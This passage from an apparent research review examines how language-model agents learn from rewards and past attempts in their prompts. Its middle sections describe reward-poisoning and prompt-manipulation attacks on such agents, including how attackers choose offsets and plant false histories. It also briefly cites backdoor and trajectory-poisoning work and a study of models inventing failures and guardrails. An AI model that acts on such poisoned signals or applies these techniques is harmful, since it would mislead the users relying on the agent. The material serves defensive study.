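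Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that position matters more than reward. However, moving the worst attempt to the end barely changed how often the model replayed it, and adding five extra copies also had little effect. If the model copied whatever was most prominent, it should have replayed both attempts more often. Its preference for the good program may have been due to the score or to its own judgment of the code. Moving the attempts with their scores inverted would separate these explanations, but the experiments did not test this.

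The model also favored its best attempt more strongly when it wrote a short thought before its program, repeating the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%. With true scores and no written thought, the rates were 3.0% and 2.5%. Again, the model may have reasoned about the code instead of the scores. But the result suggests that prompts that require an immediate answer understate how well a model can tell good attempts from bad ones.

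### What the attempts contribute without their scores

Copying attempts regardless of their quality doesn't obviously make a model better. Kwon and colleagues argue that the attempts help mainly by showing what a plausible answer to the task looks like. To test this, they damaged the attempts in several ways before putting ten of them into Qwen-3.5-9B's prompt.

| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+ (share of tests passed) | ScienceWorld score |
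|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| The record from a full ICRL run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| That record with the steps or lines reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| That record with parts of different attempts mixed | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or fragments of code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

On MBPP+, damaged programs were as useful as intact ones, although most of the mixed programs did not run. Attempts at another problem were much less useful. The ScienceWorld averages are negative because the agent can lose 100 points for a serious mistake.

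These results support the view that the model takes rather general hints from its record. They also cast doubt on how much it learned over a full run, because the record it had built was no more useful than ten independent attempts. On ScienceWorld, the record was about 10 points worse than the independent attempts and no better than attempts at a different task. This doesn't fit Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that relevant attempts are essential.

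The comparison also lacks a prompt with no attempts, so we can't tell whether damaged programs helped the model or attempts at other tasks harmed it.

### Failed attempts that shape the next one

Counting exact copies can miss cases where a model changes the details of a wrong solution but keeps its basic approach. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of imitation directly in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. They drew the problems from eight sets, choosing ones that strong open models solved on some tries but not others.

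The table shows accuracy on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on the Game of 24. Cheng and colleagues tested the commercial models only on competition mathematics because of the cost.

| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft | Game of 24, two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
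| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 79.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

Most open models lost between 10 and 35 points. The strongest commercial models lost much less, and on some of the other competitions they lost nothing. The AIME 2025 set has only 13 problems, so GPT-5's drop of about six points is uncertain.

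Cheng and colleagues treated each Game of 24 solution as a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and operations where the branches join, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. After reading a wrong solution, the models wrote solutions that were closer to it, by this count, than the solutions they wrote from scratch.

Cheng and colleagues added an explicit warning that the draft was incorrect and that the model should not copy it, which is in effect a correct score of zero. Accuracy still dropped substantially on every set of problems except one that mostly tests knowledge. This agrees with what Kwon and colleagues found when they marked every attempt as a failure. When the models identified the draft as wrong on their own, the Nemotron models mostly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

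When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy fell from round to round. Taking the most common answer from independent attempts instead improved accuracy as the number of attempts grew. Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. Its accuracy after one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only about two percentage points on AIME 2025. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

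Past attempts can therefore do harm, although they helped in Kwon and colleagues' main experiment. The results probably differ because Cheng and colleagues' main tests showed models only wrong solutions, while an agent's own record usually contains some good ones. When Cheng and colleagues mixed correct and wrong solutions, the correct ones generally raised accuracy, but the models could still struggle if most of the solutions were wrong. A history of past attempts should help most on tasks that the model already solves fairly often.

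Song and colleagues' agent did well on the same Game of 24 even though its record contained many failed attempts. Its scores showed which steps of a failed attempt were sound, so it could copy those and change the rest. A warning that the whole solution is wrong doesn't identify the sound steps. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but only a guess, because the models and measures also differed.

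### Wrong labels in ordinary prompts

Kwon and colleagues see their result as a new instance of an older finding about in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 worked examples from each of 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, then replaced the examples' labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. In three of the four cases they examined more closely, examples with only wrong labels kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct ones. In the fourth, where the model GPT-J sorted texts into categories, performance dropped by nearly 10%.

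Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, most models lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which labels were possible. The attempts in Kwon and colleagues' experiments may have helped in much the same way.

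The labels had more effect on larger models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels in tasks with two possible answers. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was reversed. Accuracy that far below 50% means the model had learned the reversed rule. The accuracy of the original GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, fell only to about the level of guessing in Wei and colleagues' tests.

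Training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to learn reversed labels from examples. When all the labels were reversed, Google's PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy on the original labels fell to 31%. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version, never fell clearly below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that the ability was restored by training on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols, so that models had to learn each label's meaning from the examples.

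These results suggest that Kwon and colleagues might have seen a stronger response to inverted scores in larger models. They tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and cheaper commercial models, and they note that models above 100 billion parameters remain untested. Instruction tuning may also have made their models less likely to follow scores that contradicted their priors.

But a model can follow reversed labels just by copying them, while using a low score requires it to avoid copying the attempt beside it. The replay results suggest that this is much harder for models, so a model that learns reversed labels easily may still make little use of inverted scores.

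### When a score tells the model something new

A model has little reason to rely on the scores in a programming problem, because it can read the earlier programs and judge them itself. If a sound program is scored 10%, ignoring the score may be the better choice. This would make the model robust to wrong scores, but it wouldn't show that the model can't learn from correct ones. It is only part of the explanation, though, because Qwen-3.5-9B passed only about a quarter of the tests on MBPP+ and can't have judged every program reliably.

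With the unseen abstracts, GPT-4.1 mini could not know what the real abstract contained, so the score was its only guide. Song and colleagues' clearest evidence of learning comes from this test. Repeating it with random and inverted scores would be a good way to settle the disagreement. If the model learned from the scores, it should lose most of its gain when they are random.

The amount of detail in the scores may also matter. Both studies used ScienceWorld, but Song and colleagues gave a score after each action. In one sample prompt, focusing on the water in a toilet earns 66 points, and most other actions earn nothing. Kwon and colleagues gave only the total for the whole attempt and asked the model to choose each action without explaining it. They did explain how to use the scores, telling the model to imitate high-scoring attempts and avoid repeating low-scoring ones.

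Wrong scores may mislead an agent more when they are written as words than as numbers. Kwon and colleagues repeated their ScienceWorld experiment with the scores written as "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" or "success". Performance was now clearly worse with inverted scores than with true ones, though the two had been indistinguishable when the scores were numbers. This may help explain why inverted verdicts, which were also in words, made a large difference in text classification.

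No direct reply to Kwon and colleagues seems to have appeared yet. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest related work. It proves that a very simple attention model, given suitable training, can imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm on a type of bandit. This shows that such a model can learn from rewards in its context, but not that ordinary language models do so when they retry a task.

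Wrong scores can affect a model that ignores the scores in its prompt if the program that builds the prompt uses them to choose which past attempts to include. Kwon and colleagues found that the model did better when its prompt contained the highest-scoring past attempts than when it contained the lowest-scoring ones. If the scores were inverted, a program that selects the highest-scoring attempts would fill the prompt with bad ones, and the model would tend to copy them.

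## Rewards corrupted by an attacker

An attacker can do more harm than the same number of random errors, because the attacker chooses how to change the rewards. In text classification, flipping a tenth of the verdicts at random did little harm. But Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) found in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* that Thompson sampling lost three times as much as usual in a bandit game when an attacker altered a tenth of the rewards.

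Reward poisoning, in which an attacker alters an agent's rewards, works on an agent in use only if the agent still reads those rewards. Many conventional agents learn during training and then follow a fixed policy, which picks each action from the current situation alone. Altering their rewards after training has no effect, so an attacker has to corrupt the training. An ICRL agent keeps learning while in use, and each reward in its context can affect its later choices. An attacker who can alter those rewards can therefore influence the agent without access to its weights or training data.

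### A small network that learns from a record of play

Sasnauskas and colleagues attacked the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a type of network that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its input is a list of situations, actions and rewards, and its output is a probability for each action. It has the same basic design as GPT-2, an early language model, but it is not a language model itself. It is tiny, starts from random weights and never receives text.

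To train the network, researchers generate many games in which they know the best action. For each game, they give the network a record of play and adjust its weights so that it predicts that action. After enough games, it can predict the best action in a new game from the record alone. Its weights stay fixed during the new game, and the record starts empty and grows by one entry per step.

The main test is a bandit game with five arms and 500 rounds. Each arm's average payoff is between 0 and 1, and individual payoffs typically differ from it by about 0.3. Regret is calculated only from true payoffs. A player who chose arms at random would have a regret of about 167 over the game, and one who always played the second-best arm would have a regret of about 83.

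### How the attack and the defense work

In each round, there is a 40% chance that the attacker alters the reward before the network sees it. The attacker has a fixed offset φ for each arm, so after playing arm i the network sees

true reward + φ(i) with probability 0.4, and the true reward otherwise.

The network isn't told which rewards are false. The square root of the sum of the squared offsets should be at most 3, and the attacker receives a penalty for exceeding this limit. The attacker is a program that learns by trial and error which offsets most reduce the network's true reward.

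This budget is large enough to make the best arm look worse than another. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.9 and another arm has an average of 0.5. The budget allows offsets of −2 and +2, which make the best arm's average appear to be 0.9 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.1 and the other arm's 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3. An agent that trusts these averages will prefer the worse arm, and more plays will only make it more certain. Random flips have this effect only when more than half of the verdicts are wrong, but here the attacker also controls the size of the errors.

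The defense is to train the network under attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues ran 200 games in parallel, each with its own attacker. After each round of games, they trained the attackers to do more harm and the network to identify the truly best arm despite the altered record. They then tested the defended network against attackers trained on a different copy of it, so that the test would not repeat attacks from its training.

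The table shows regret over 500 rounds with 40% of rewards altered. In the third column, each player faces attackers trained against that type of player. In the last column, the offsets are random but stay the same throughout the game.

| Player | Honest rewards | Trained attacker | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Defended network | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
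| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

With uncorrupted rewards, Thompson sampling did best. Under attack, it did slightly worse than always choosing the second-best arm. The attack didn't have to be tailored to the algorithm, since attackers trained against the undefended network harmed Thompson sampling just as much.

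Training under attack cut the network's regret by more than half, though the network did slightly worse when the rewards were unaltered. Its advantage over Thompson sampling grew with the share of altered rewards. In a related test with attackers trained for longer, Thompson sampling's regret was 27 when they altered 10% of rewards, 52 at 20% and 94 at 40%, compared with 14, 18 and 23 for the network trained under attack.

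### Why the robust algorithms barely helped

Two of the algorithms in the table were designed for corrupted rewards, yet they did only slightly better than the ordinary versions. The trimmed version of UCB discards the highest and lowest rewards for each arm before averaging the rest. If 40% of rewards may be false, it discards 40% from each end and keeps the middle fifth.

In the example above, about 40% of the best arm's rewards are near −1.1, and the rest are spread around 0.9. Trimming the bottom removes the false rewards, but trimming the top removes the highest true ones, so the remaining rewards average about 0.57. The reverse happens with the other arm, whose trimmed average is about 0.83, so the worse arm still looks better.

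Robust Thompson sampling adds an allowance for tampering, and a large allowance makes it explore far too much. With the setting recommended for an unknown amount of tampering, it lost about 49 even when no rewards were tampered with. Sasnauskas and colleagues reduced the allowance until the algorithm did well in their game, but it then behaved much like ordinary Thompson sampling.

Mathematical guarantees don't help much against an attack this large either. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) summarizes results for bandits with corrupted rewards. One of the stronger results limits the extra regret to about K × C, where K is the number of arms and C is the total change to the rewards (ignoring constants and logarithms). Sasnauskas and colleagues put C at about 120 for their five-armed game, so the limit is about 600. The guarantee rules nothing out, because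 no player can lose more than 500 in this game.

### What the defended network seems to have learned

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the defended network does better because its training gave it information about what kinds of games to expect. All its training games had average rewards between 0 and 1, so a reward of −1.1 is almost certainly false, and the network can learn to ignore it. The general-purpose algorithms did not have this information.

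Learning to discard implausible rewards can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have helped the network cope with random offsets. The defended network lost 38.7 under random offsets and the undefended one lost 37.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

The network may instead have learned the attackers' habits. Attackers tend to lower the rewards of good arms, so signs of tampering can reveal which arm is good. A second bandit game, in which ten arms have related payoffs, supports this explanation. The defended network lost 3.9 with unaltered rewards but only 1.4 when attackers altered a fifth of them, so the attack seems to have helped it. Random offsets follow no such pattern, so they don't help identify the best arm.

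A defense that relies on an attacker's usual tactics should fail when those tactics change. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained an adaptive attacker, a network that reads the game so far and can change its tactics during play. Against this attacker, a network that had trained only against fixed offsets had a regret of 88.1, up from 22.8 against the usual attackers. The undefended network's regret was 97.9, so the defense helped little. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret to 37.1, but the resulting network had a regret of 21.3 with uncorrupted rewards, compared with 13.8 for the network trained against fixed offsets.

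In Sasnauskas and colleagues' game, chance decides which rounds the attacker can alter. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers an attacker who sees the action and its true reward before deciding whether to interfere. This attacker can save its budget for rounds in which the agent tries an action it rarely plays. A few false rewards can be enough to mislead the agent about that action, because it has little other evidence. In the bandit games with noisy rewards but no attacker, a single unlucky reward could stop a greedy player from ever returning to the best arm, and an attacker could cause this on purpose.

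The defense also requires knowing the right answers during training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the correct arms in the training data with the second-best ones, the defended network's regret rose to 41.2 under attack and 25.9 with uncorrupted rewards. The best action is easy to supply in a simulated bandit game, but nobody knows it in advance in many tasks that people give to language-model agents.

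### Poisoned rewards in a grid

The defense also worked in a multi-step task. The agent moves for 200 steps around a five-by-five grid and sees only its own position. One square earns 1 point for each step the agent spends there, and another earns 2. The attacker can again alter 40% of the rewards, raising or lowering each by 1. Attackers trained against the undefended network cut its score from 306.8 to 143.5. Attackers trained against the defended network cut its score only from 267.4 to 242.2, but the defense lowered the score with unaltered rewards by about 13%.

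A false reward can lead an agent to a worse action even when it makes the better one look more attractive. In one attack from the training runs, the attacker raised the reward of the better square from 2 to 3. The network had never seen a 3 in its original training, and it settled on a square with a low reward instead. After another round of training, the same change no longer affected its choice. An agent that compared rewards by size would have favored the better square, so the failure came from the unfamiliar number and not from a reasonable inference about false evidence.

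### Language models and false results

Sasnauskas and colleagues didn't test a language model. The closest experiment on one is in *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which uses a game called a dueling bandit. In each round, the agent picks two arms and learns only which of them won. The better arm wins more often but not every time. The agent may pick the same arm twice, and ideally it picks the best arm twice in every round. Strong regret measures how far both chosen arms fall short of the best one, while weak regret measures this only for the better of the two.

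GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, played five-armed games of 2,000 rounds. Its prompt contained the number of wins for each pair of arms and an instruction to reason before choosing. In games where the arms had a consistent ranking, it quickly found the best arm and had lower weak regret than the classical algorithms. But it kept pairing that arm with others instead of picking it twice, so its strong regret continued to grow.

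Xia and colleagues then put a false history into the prompt, in which every other arm had already beaten the best arm ten times, but left the arms' real chances of winning unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo got stuck comparing weaker arms. The size of the effect is uncertain because Xia and colleagues show it in charts without giving numbers, and they ran each language-model experiment only five times.

The false results should have had only a brief effect. In the easier game, the best arm beats the second-best about 71% of the time. After ten false losses, it would take about 24 real duels between them for the best arm's recorded win rate to rise above 50%. Correcting the record against all four opponents would take about 70 duels, a small part of a 2,000-round game. The harm lasted because GPT-4 Turbo did not keep testing the best arm. This resembles the suffix failures that GPT-4 showed when its rewards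 were noisy but not corrupted.

### A lower bound and the assumption behind it

Xia and colleagues also prove that an attacker who manipulates the prompt can force a language model to incur regret. With T rounds, K arms and at most Φ manipulations, the expected regret is at least proportional to the smaller of Φ and T/K. When the model picks the best arm, the attacker changes the prompt to remove that arm from the duel, but leaves the rewards unchanged. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes reward poisoning from action poisoning, in which the attacker changes the action the learner selected. Xia and colleagues' attack is closer to action poisoning.

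The proof assumes that, in the worst case, a model with an untampered prompt picks pairs of arms uniformly at random. A random pair includes the best arm with probability 2/K, so the model picks it in about 2T/K rounds. Suppose the attacker removes it with probability p each time until the budget runs out, and each removal costs at least ε, the gap between the best arm and the others. The expected regret is then at least

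p × ε × min(2T/K, Φ).

This is little evidence of how much harm the attack does, because a model that chose at random would do badly anyway. With five arms, 2,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, the bound can't exceed 0.1 × 800 = 80. But a model that picked pairs at random would have a strong regret of about 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 320 even without an attacker, because each arm in a pair has a four-in-five chance of being 0.1 worse than the best.

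A model can also do worse than choosing at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 sometimes got stuck comparing weaker arms in the harder game, even when the prompt hadn't been tampered with. In the example above, a model that never picked the best arm would have a strong regret of 400. The experiment with the false history is therefore better evidence than the theorem that language models are vulnerable.

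### Pairing the model with a classical algorithm

As a remedy, Xia and colleagues let the model suggest arms but leave the final decision to an ordinary program. Their method, LEAD (LLM with Enhanced Algorithmic Dueling), works as follows:

1. The model suggests two arms, and the program has them duel repeatedly until one is clearly ahead or they reach a set limit.
2. The winner duels each of the remaining arms in the same way.
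3. If it loses to any of them, the program stops trusting the suggestion and runs one round of a classical algorithm, Interleaved Filter 2. This compares a leading arm with all the others and drops any arm that is clearly worse.
4. The program then asks the model for another suggestion, and the process repeats until one arm remains.

A good suggestion saves time by bringing the best arm into the duels early, and the number of duels wasted on a bad one is limited. Xia and colleagues prove that LEAD's expected regret grows no faster than K × log T / ε, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, whatever the model suggests. Here ε is now the gap between the best two arms. Since log T grows very slowly, the average loss per round approaches zero in a long game. They also prove that some checking is necessary, because an algorithm that followed every suggestion would lose heavily if the model always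 recommended bad arms.

In the tests, LEAD found the best arm within 2,000 rounds despite the false history. It also did so when the prompt told the model to minimize its reward. GPT-4 Turbo's regret kept growing when it played alone.

However, this remedy works only if the program receives accurate results. Xia and colleagues changed what the model read but not the duels that LEAD ran for itself. An attacker who could alter the duels' outcomes would also mislead the classical algorithm, which might permanently drop the best arm after a run of false losses. Thompson sampling's regret of 94.3 shows how badly a classical algorithm can do when the rewards themselves are false. A designer needs to know whether an attacker could change the rewards before the program records them, or could change only the text that the model reads afterwards. If only the text is at risk, a separate record and a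 simple algorithm offer good protection.

### Evidence on current language-model agents

Direct measurements of reward poisoning against language-model agents still seem rare. According to *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), existing attacks on agents that learn from experience mainly target the agents' memory or the lessons they write. Such attacks can work without changing any reward. In *SkillPoison* (2026), for example, the attacker can select which successful attempts the agent learns from but can't alter the verdicts on them. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) examines whether a language model can diagnose a corrupted source of rewards when it has a verified record to check against.

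Kwon and colleagues' models hardly relied on scores when retrying a task, so an attacker who changed only the scores would have had little effect on them. An agent in a bandit game is more vulnerable because it has no earlier answers to judge for itself.

Language models sometimes follow false scores even when they can read the answers being scored. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that when GPT-4.1 used scores to revise a chatbot's instructions, misleading scores raised the share of harmful answers by up to 48 percentage points at the worst point in the process. Harmful queries with genuine scores did not raise this share when the scores measured helpfulness, but they raised it by 16 and 18 points with two other measures.

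## Lessons that a model writes from lucky or unlucky outcomes

Bad luck can mislead an agent even without an attacker, and the effect may last longer if the agent turns the outcome into a rule. In many agents, the model writes a short lesson after an attempt, and the next prompt includes that lesson instead of, or alongside, the full record of the attempt and its reward. If the verdict behind the lesson was wrong or due to chance, the lesson can still affect later choices after the verdict is no longer in the prompt.

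### From a verdict to a lesson

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, set out the procedure that many later agents follow:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. This can be a set of tests, a fixed rule or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model reads it together with the verdict, and writes down what went wrong and what to do next time.
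4. The program puts this lesson in the prompt for the next attempt. It usually keeps only the latest one to three lessons.

In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, goes to the wrong desk and fails. It then writes that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeds on the second attempt. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks.

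For programming problems, the model also wrote the tests that judged its programs. Shinn and colleagues checked these verdicts against the real tests, with GPT-4 as the model:

| Problems | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Passed own tests but wrong | Failed own tests but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
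| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

The second-to-last column is a share of the programs that passed, and the last column is a share of those that failed. On the Python version of MBPP, most of the programs that failed the model's own tests were correct.

Shinn and colleagues blame the drop on this set on wrong programs that passed, because the agent stops and submits as soon as its tests pass. They consider the opposite error less harmful, since the agent may notice that a test is faulty and keep its program. But a wrong first program that passes gets the same result as it would without Reflexion, so this error can't push the score below GPT-4's own. For that, the agent has to replace correct programs with wrong ones, and it has a reason to do so only when a correct program fails a test. The two errors probably work together: the agent changes a correct program to satisfy a faulty test,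 and the new program passes. (A drop of three points could also be partly chance.)

Lessons written without test results did not help. On the 50 Rust problems, accuracy was 52% when the model wrote lessons without running tests, 60% when it ran tests but wrote no lessons, and 68% when it did both. This is weak evidence, because each 8-point difference is only four problems.

Reflexion stops once an attempt passes, so it writes lessons only after failures and never after a lucky success. After an unlucky failure, the lesson explains a mistake that the agent may never have made.

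### How one failure becomes a rule

Suppose that option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 40%. An agent has tried each option 20 times and succeeded 12 times with A and 8 times with B. It rightly picks A again, but A fails by chance. The agent then writes "Avoid option A", and its next prompt contains no other information about the two options.

An agent that kept a count would hardly change its mind. A standard estimate for an option with s successes and f failures, which Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, uses for a learner with no initial opinion, is

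(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The failure lowers the estimate for A from 13/22 (59%) to 13/23 (57%), while the estimate for B stays at 9/22 (41%). A would have to fail ten times in a row before its estimate fell below B's, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The written rule needs only one failure, which has a 40% chance.

The lesson leaves out A's 12 successes, the number of tries and the fact that B's record is worse. The agent now loses an average of four successes in every 20 runs, and it can't discover this because it collects no more results for A. If B fails too, the model may write "Avoid option B". The two lessons then give the agent no way to tell the 60% option from the 40% one.

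If A had failed on its first try, the count would favor B as well, with 33% for A against 50% for the untried B. But the count also shows that A has been tried only once, so an algorithm like UCB would soon go back to it. The written lesson "Avoid option A" doesn't record whether A failed once or fifty times.

### Holding the decision fixed and changing the luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether current models make this kind of error. The study has 256 invented situations in which an agent repeats a routine job, such as sending invoices, and can use either of two tools. A log of the last 180 to 365 runs shows that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The tools cost the same. The gap is large enough that no single further result would change which tool is the better choice.

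Nakayashiki scripted the previous run to separate luck from skill. The agent had used the better tool in half of the scripts and the worse tool in the other half. Each choice appeared once with a success and once with a temporary error, so the outcome did not depend on the quality of the decision and gave the agent no reason to change its next choice.

Eleven models then wrote lessons from these runs. Their instructions came, with small changes, from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents that uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure. A fresh session of the same model read one of the resulting memory items and named the tool it would call first in the next run. Unlike the agent in the example above, it also saw the full log and result of the previous run, so it could check the lesson against the evidence.

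In one condition, the memory item was the model's own lesson. In the control conditions, it was the lesson from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the job, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting the 90,084 answers.

### How much of the luck reached the next choice

When the better tool failed by bad luck, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases if they read a lesson written from that failure. The rate was 0.4% when an irrelevant fact replaced the lesson, so the failure alone hardly affected them. It was also 0.4% when the lesson was written from a success.

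Nakayashiki's main measure removes whatever effect the reported failure has by itself. After a success of the better tool, the models chose the worse one in 0.1% of cases with either the lesson or the irrelevant fact. The effect of the lesson is therefore

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points,

with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. If the tools' success rates differ by 25 points, this lowers the chance that the next run succeeds by about 3 points.

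The average hides large differences between models. These are the shares of choices that went to the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance:

| Model | Irrelevant fact | Own lesson | Lesson with a note on luck | Same instruction after both outcomes | Bare order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 50.0% |
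| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 41.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

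Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed the bare instruction, but both followed lessons they had written themselves in more than a tenth of cases. A test using only planted false instructions would therefore have missed the problem in these two models.

Each model read only lessons that it had written itself, so the table can't show whether a model went wrong in writing or in reading. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the model seems to have gone wrong in reading too. Qwen's lesson was to try the other backup tool if the first one fails during a run. When Qwen read this before a new run, it started with the other tool, although its stated reason mentioned that failures were independent. Grok went further in its lesson and called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". Claude Opus 5.5, in contrast, wrote in one of its lessons to expect a failure in about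 one run in eight, and gave both tools' success rates.

### When the effect shrinks or disappears

The lesson had almost no effect unless the prompt also reported the failure. When the prompt instead reported that the better tool had succeeded, models given the same lesson chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. This suggests that one good result may be enough to cancel out a bad lesson when the model can also see the log. It is unclear whether the lesson's advice mattered or whether the lesson only mentioned the failure a second time, because Nakayashiki did not test a memory item that reported the failure without giving advice.

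Most of the effect came from situations where switching tools was not clearly wrong. In half of all the situations, the log included a note that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, and the effect was 4.2 points. Without that note, the effect was 18.1 points, but switching was more reasonable because a tool that had just failed might still be broken. Only the 4.2-point effect measures a clear error, though the lesson gave the reader no new evidence in either case.

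Lessons written after lucky successes had no measurable effect on average. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, the models chose it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. Only DeepSeek showed a possible effect, with 8 wrong choices out of 256 with the lesson and none with the irrelevant fact.

One likely reason for the difference is that, after a failure, the model is told to explain why the run failed and suggest how to prevent this in future, which assumes that there was something to fix. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, found a similar problem when a model edits the prompts and filters around an agent. In single proposals, the model invented failures only when three conditions were all present: a pattern that looked like a rule, an open-ended set of rules, and an instruction that assumed there had been failures.

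The results of Nakayashiki's two alternative instructions fit this explanation. One added a note asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, which lowered the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same wording after successes and failures and let the model answer that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither clearly helped Mistral. Both might also make a model slower to react when a tool really has broken, but the study did not test this.

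The study covers a single lesson, read once, in artificial situations, and each model wrote only one lesson per case. Language models did most of the research, and no outside human reviewer has checked it. The public records and the advance plan make the numbers easier to trust, but a replication would be useful, particularly one in which the reader can't see the log.

### Good and bad luck in a raw record

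In an older experiment, a model that read raw results showed the opposite imbalance. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, choose between pairs of slot machines that paid out 25% or 75% of the time. They fitted its choices with the same formula as the study of rigid bandit players, but allowed two learning rates. The fitted rate was 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones.

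With these rates, a single win would raise an estimate from 0.50 to about 0.94, and it would take six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.50. A lucky start would therefore have a lasting effect on the estimate, and bad luck would change it very little.

When the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins, so it gave more weight to results that confirmed its own choice. But when the prompt said someone else had played, the model gave good and bad results equal weight.

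Godara's analysis of human choices casts some doubt on the fitted rates. A learner that counts successes and failures has no bias, but its learning rate falls as evidence builds up. After n tries of an option, the learning rate for the next result is 1/(n + 3), which is 1/3 at first and 1/13 after ten tries. Such a learner switches options less and less often. A formula with constant rates can reproduce this only if its rates for wins and losses differ, so fitting it gives the appearance of a bias that isn't there. This could also explain why Schubert and colleagues found the same asymmetry in small networks trained to play these games well. But Godara mainly studied games that reveal both options' results, and the analysis doesn't show that this error could produce a gap as large as 0.87 against 0.10.

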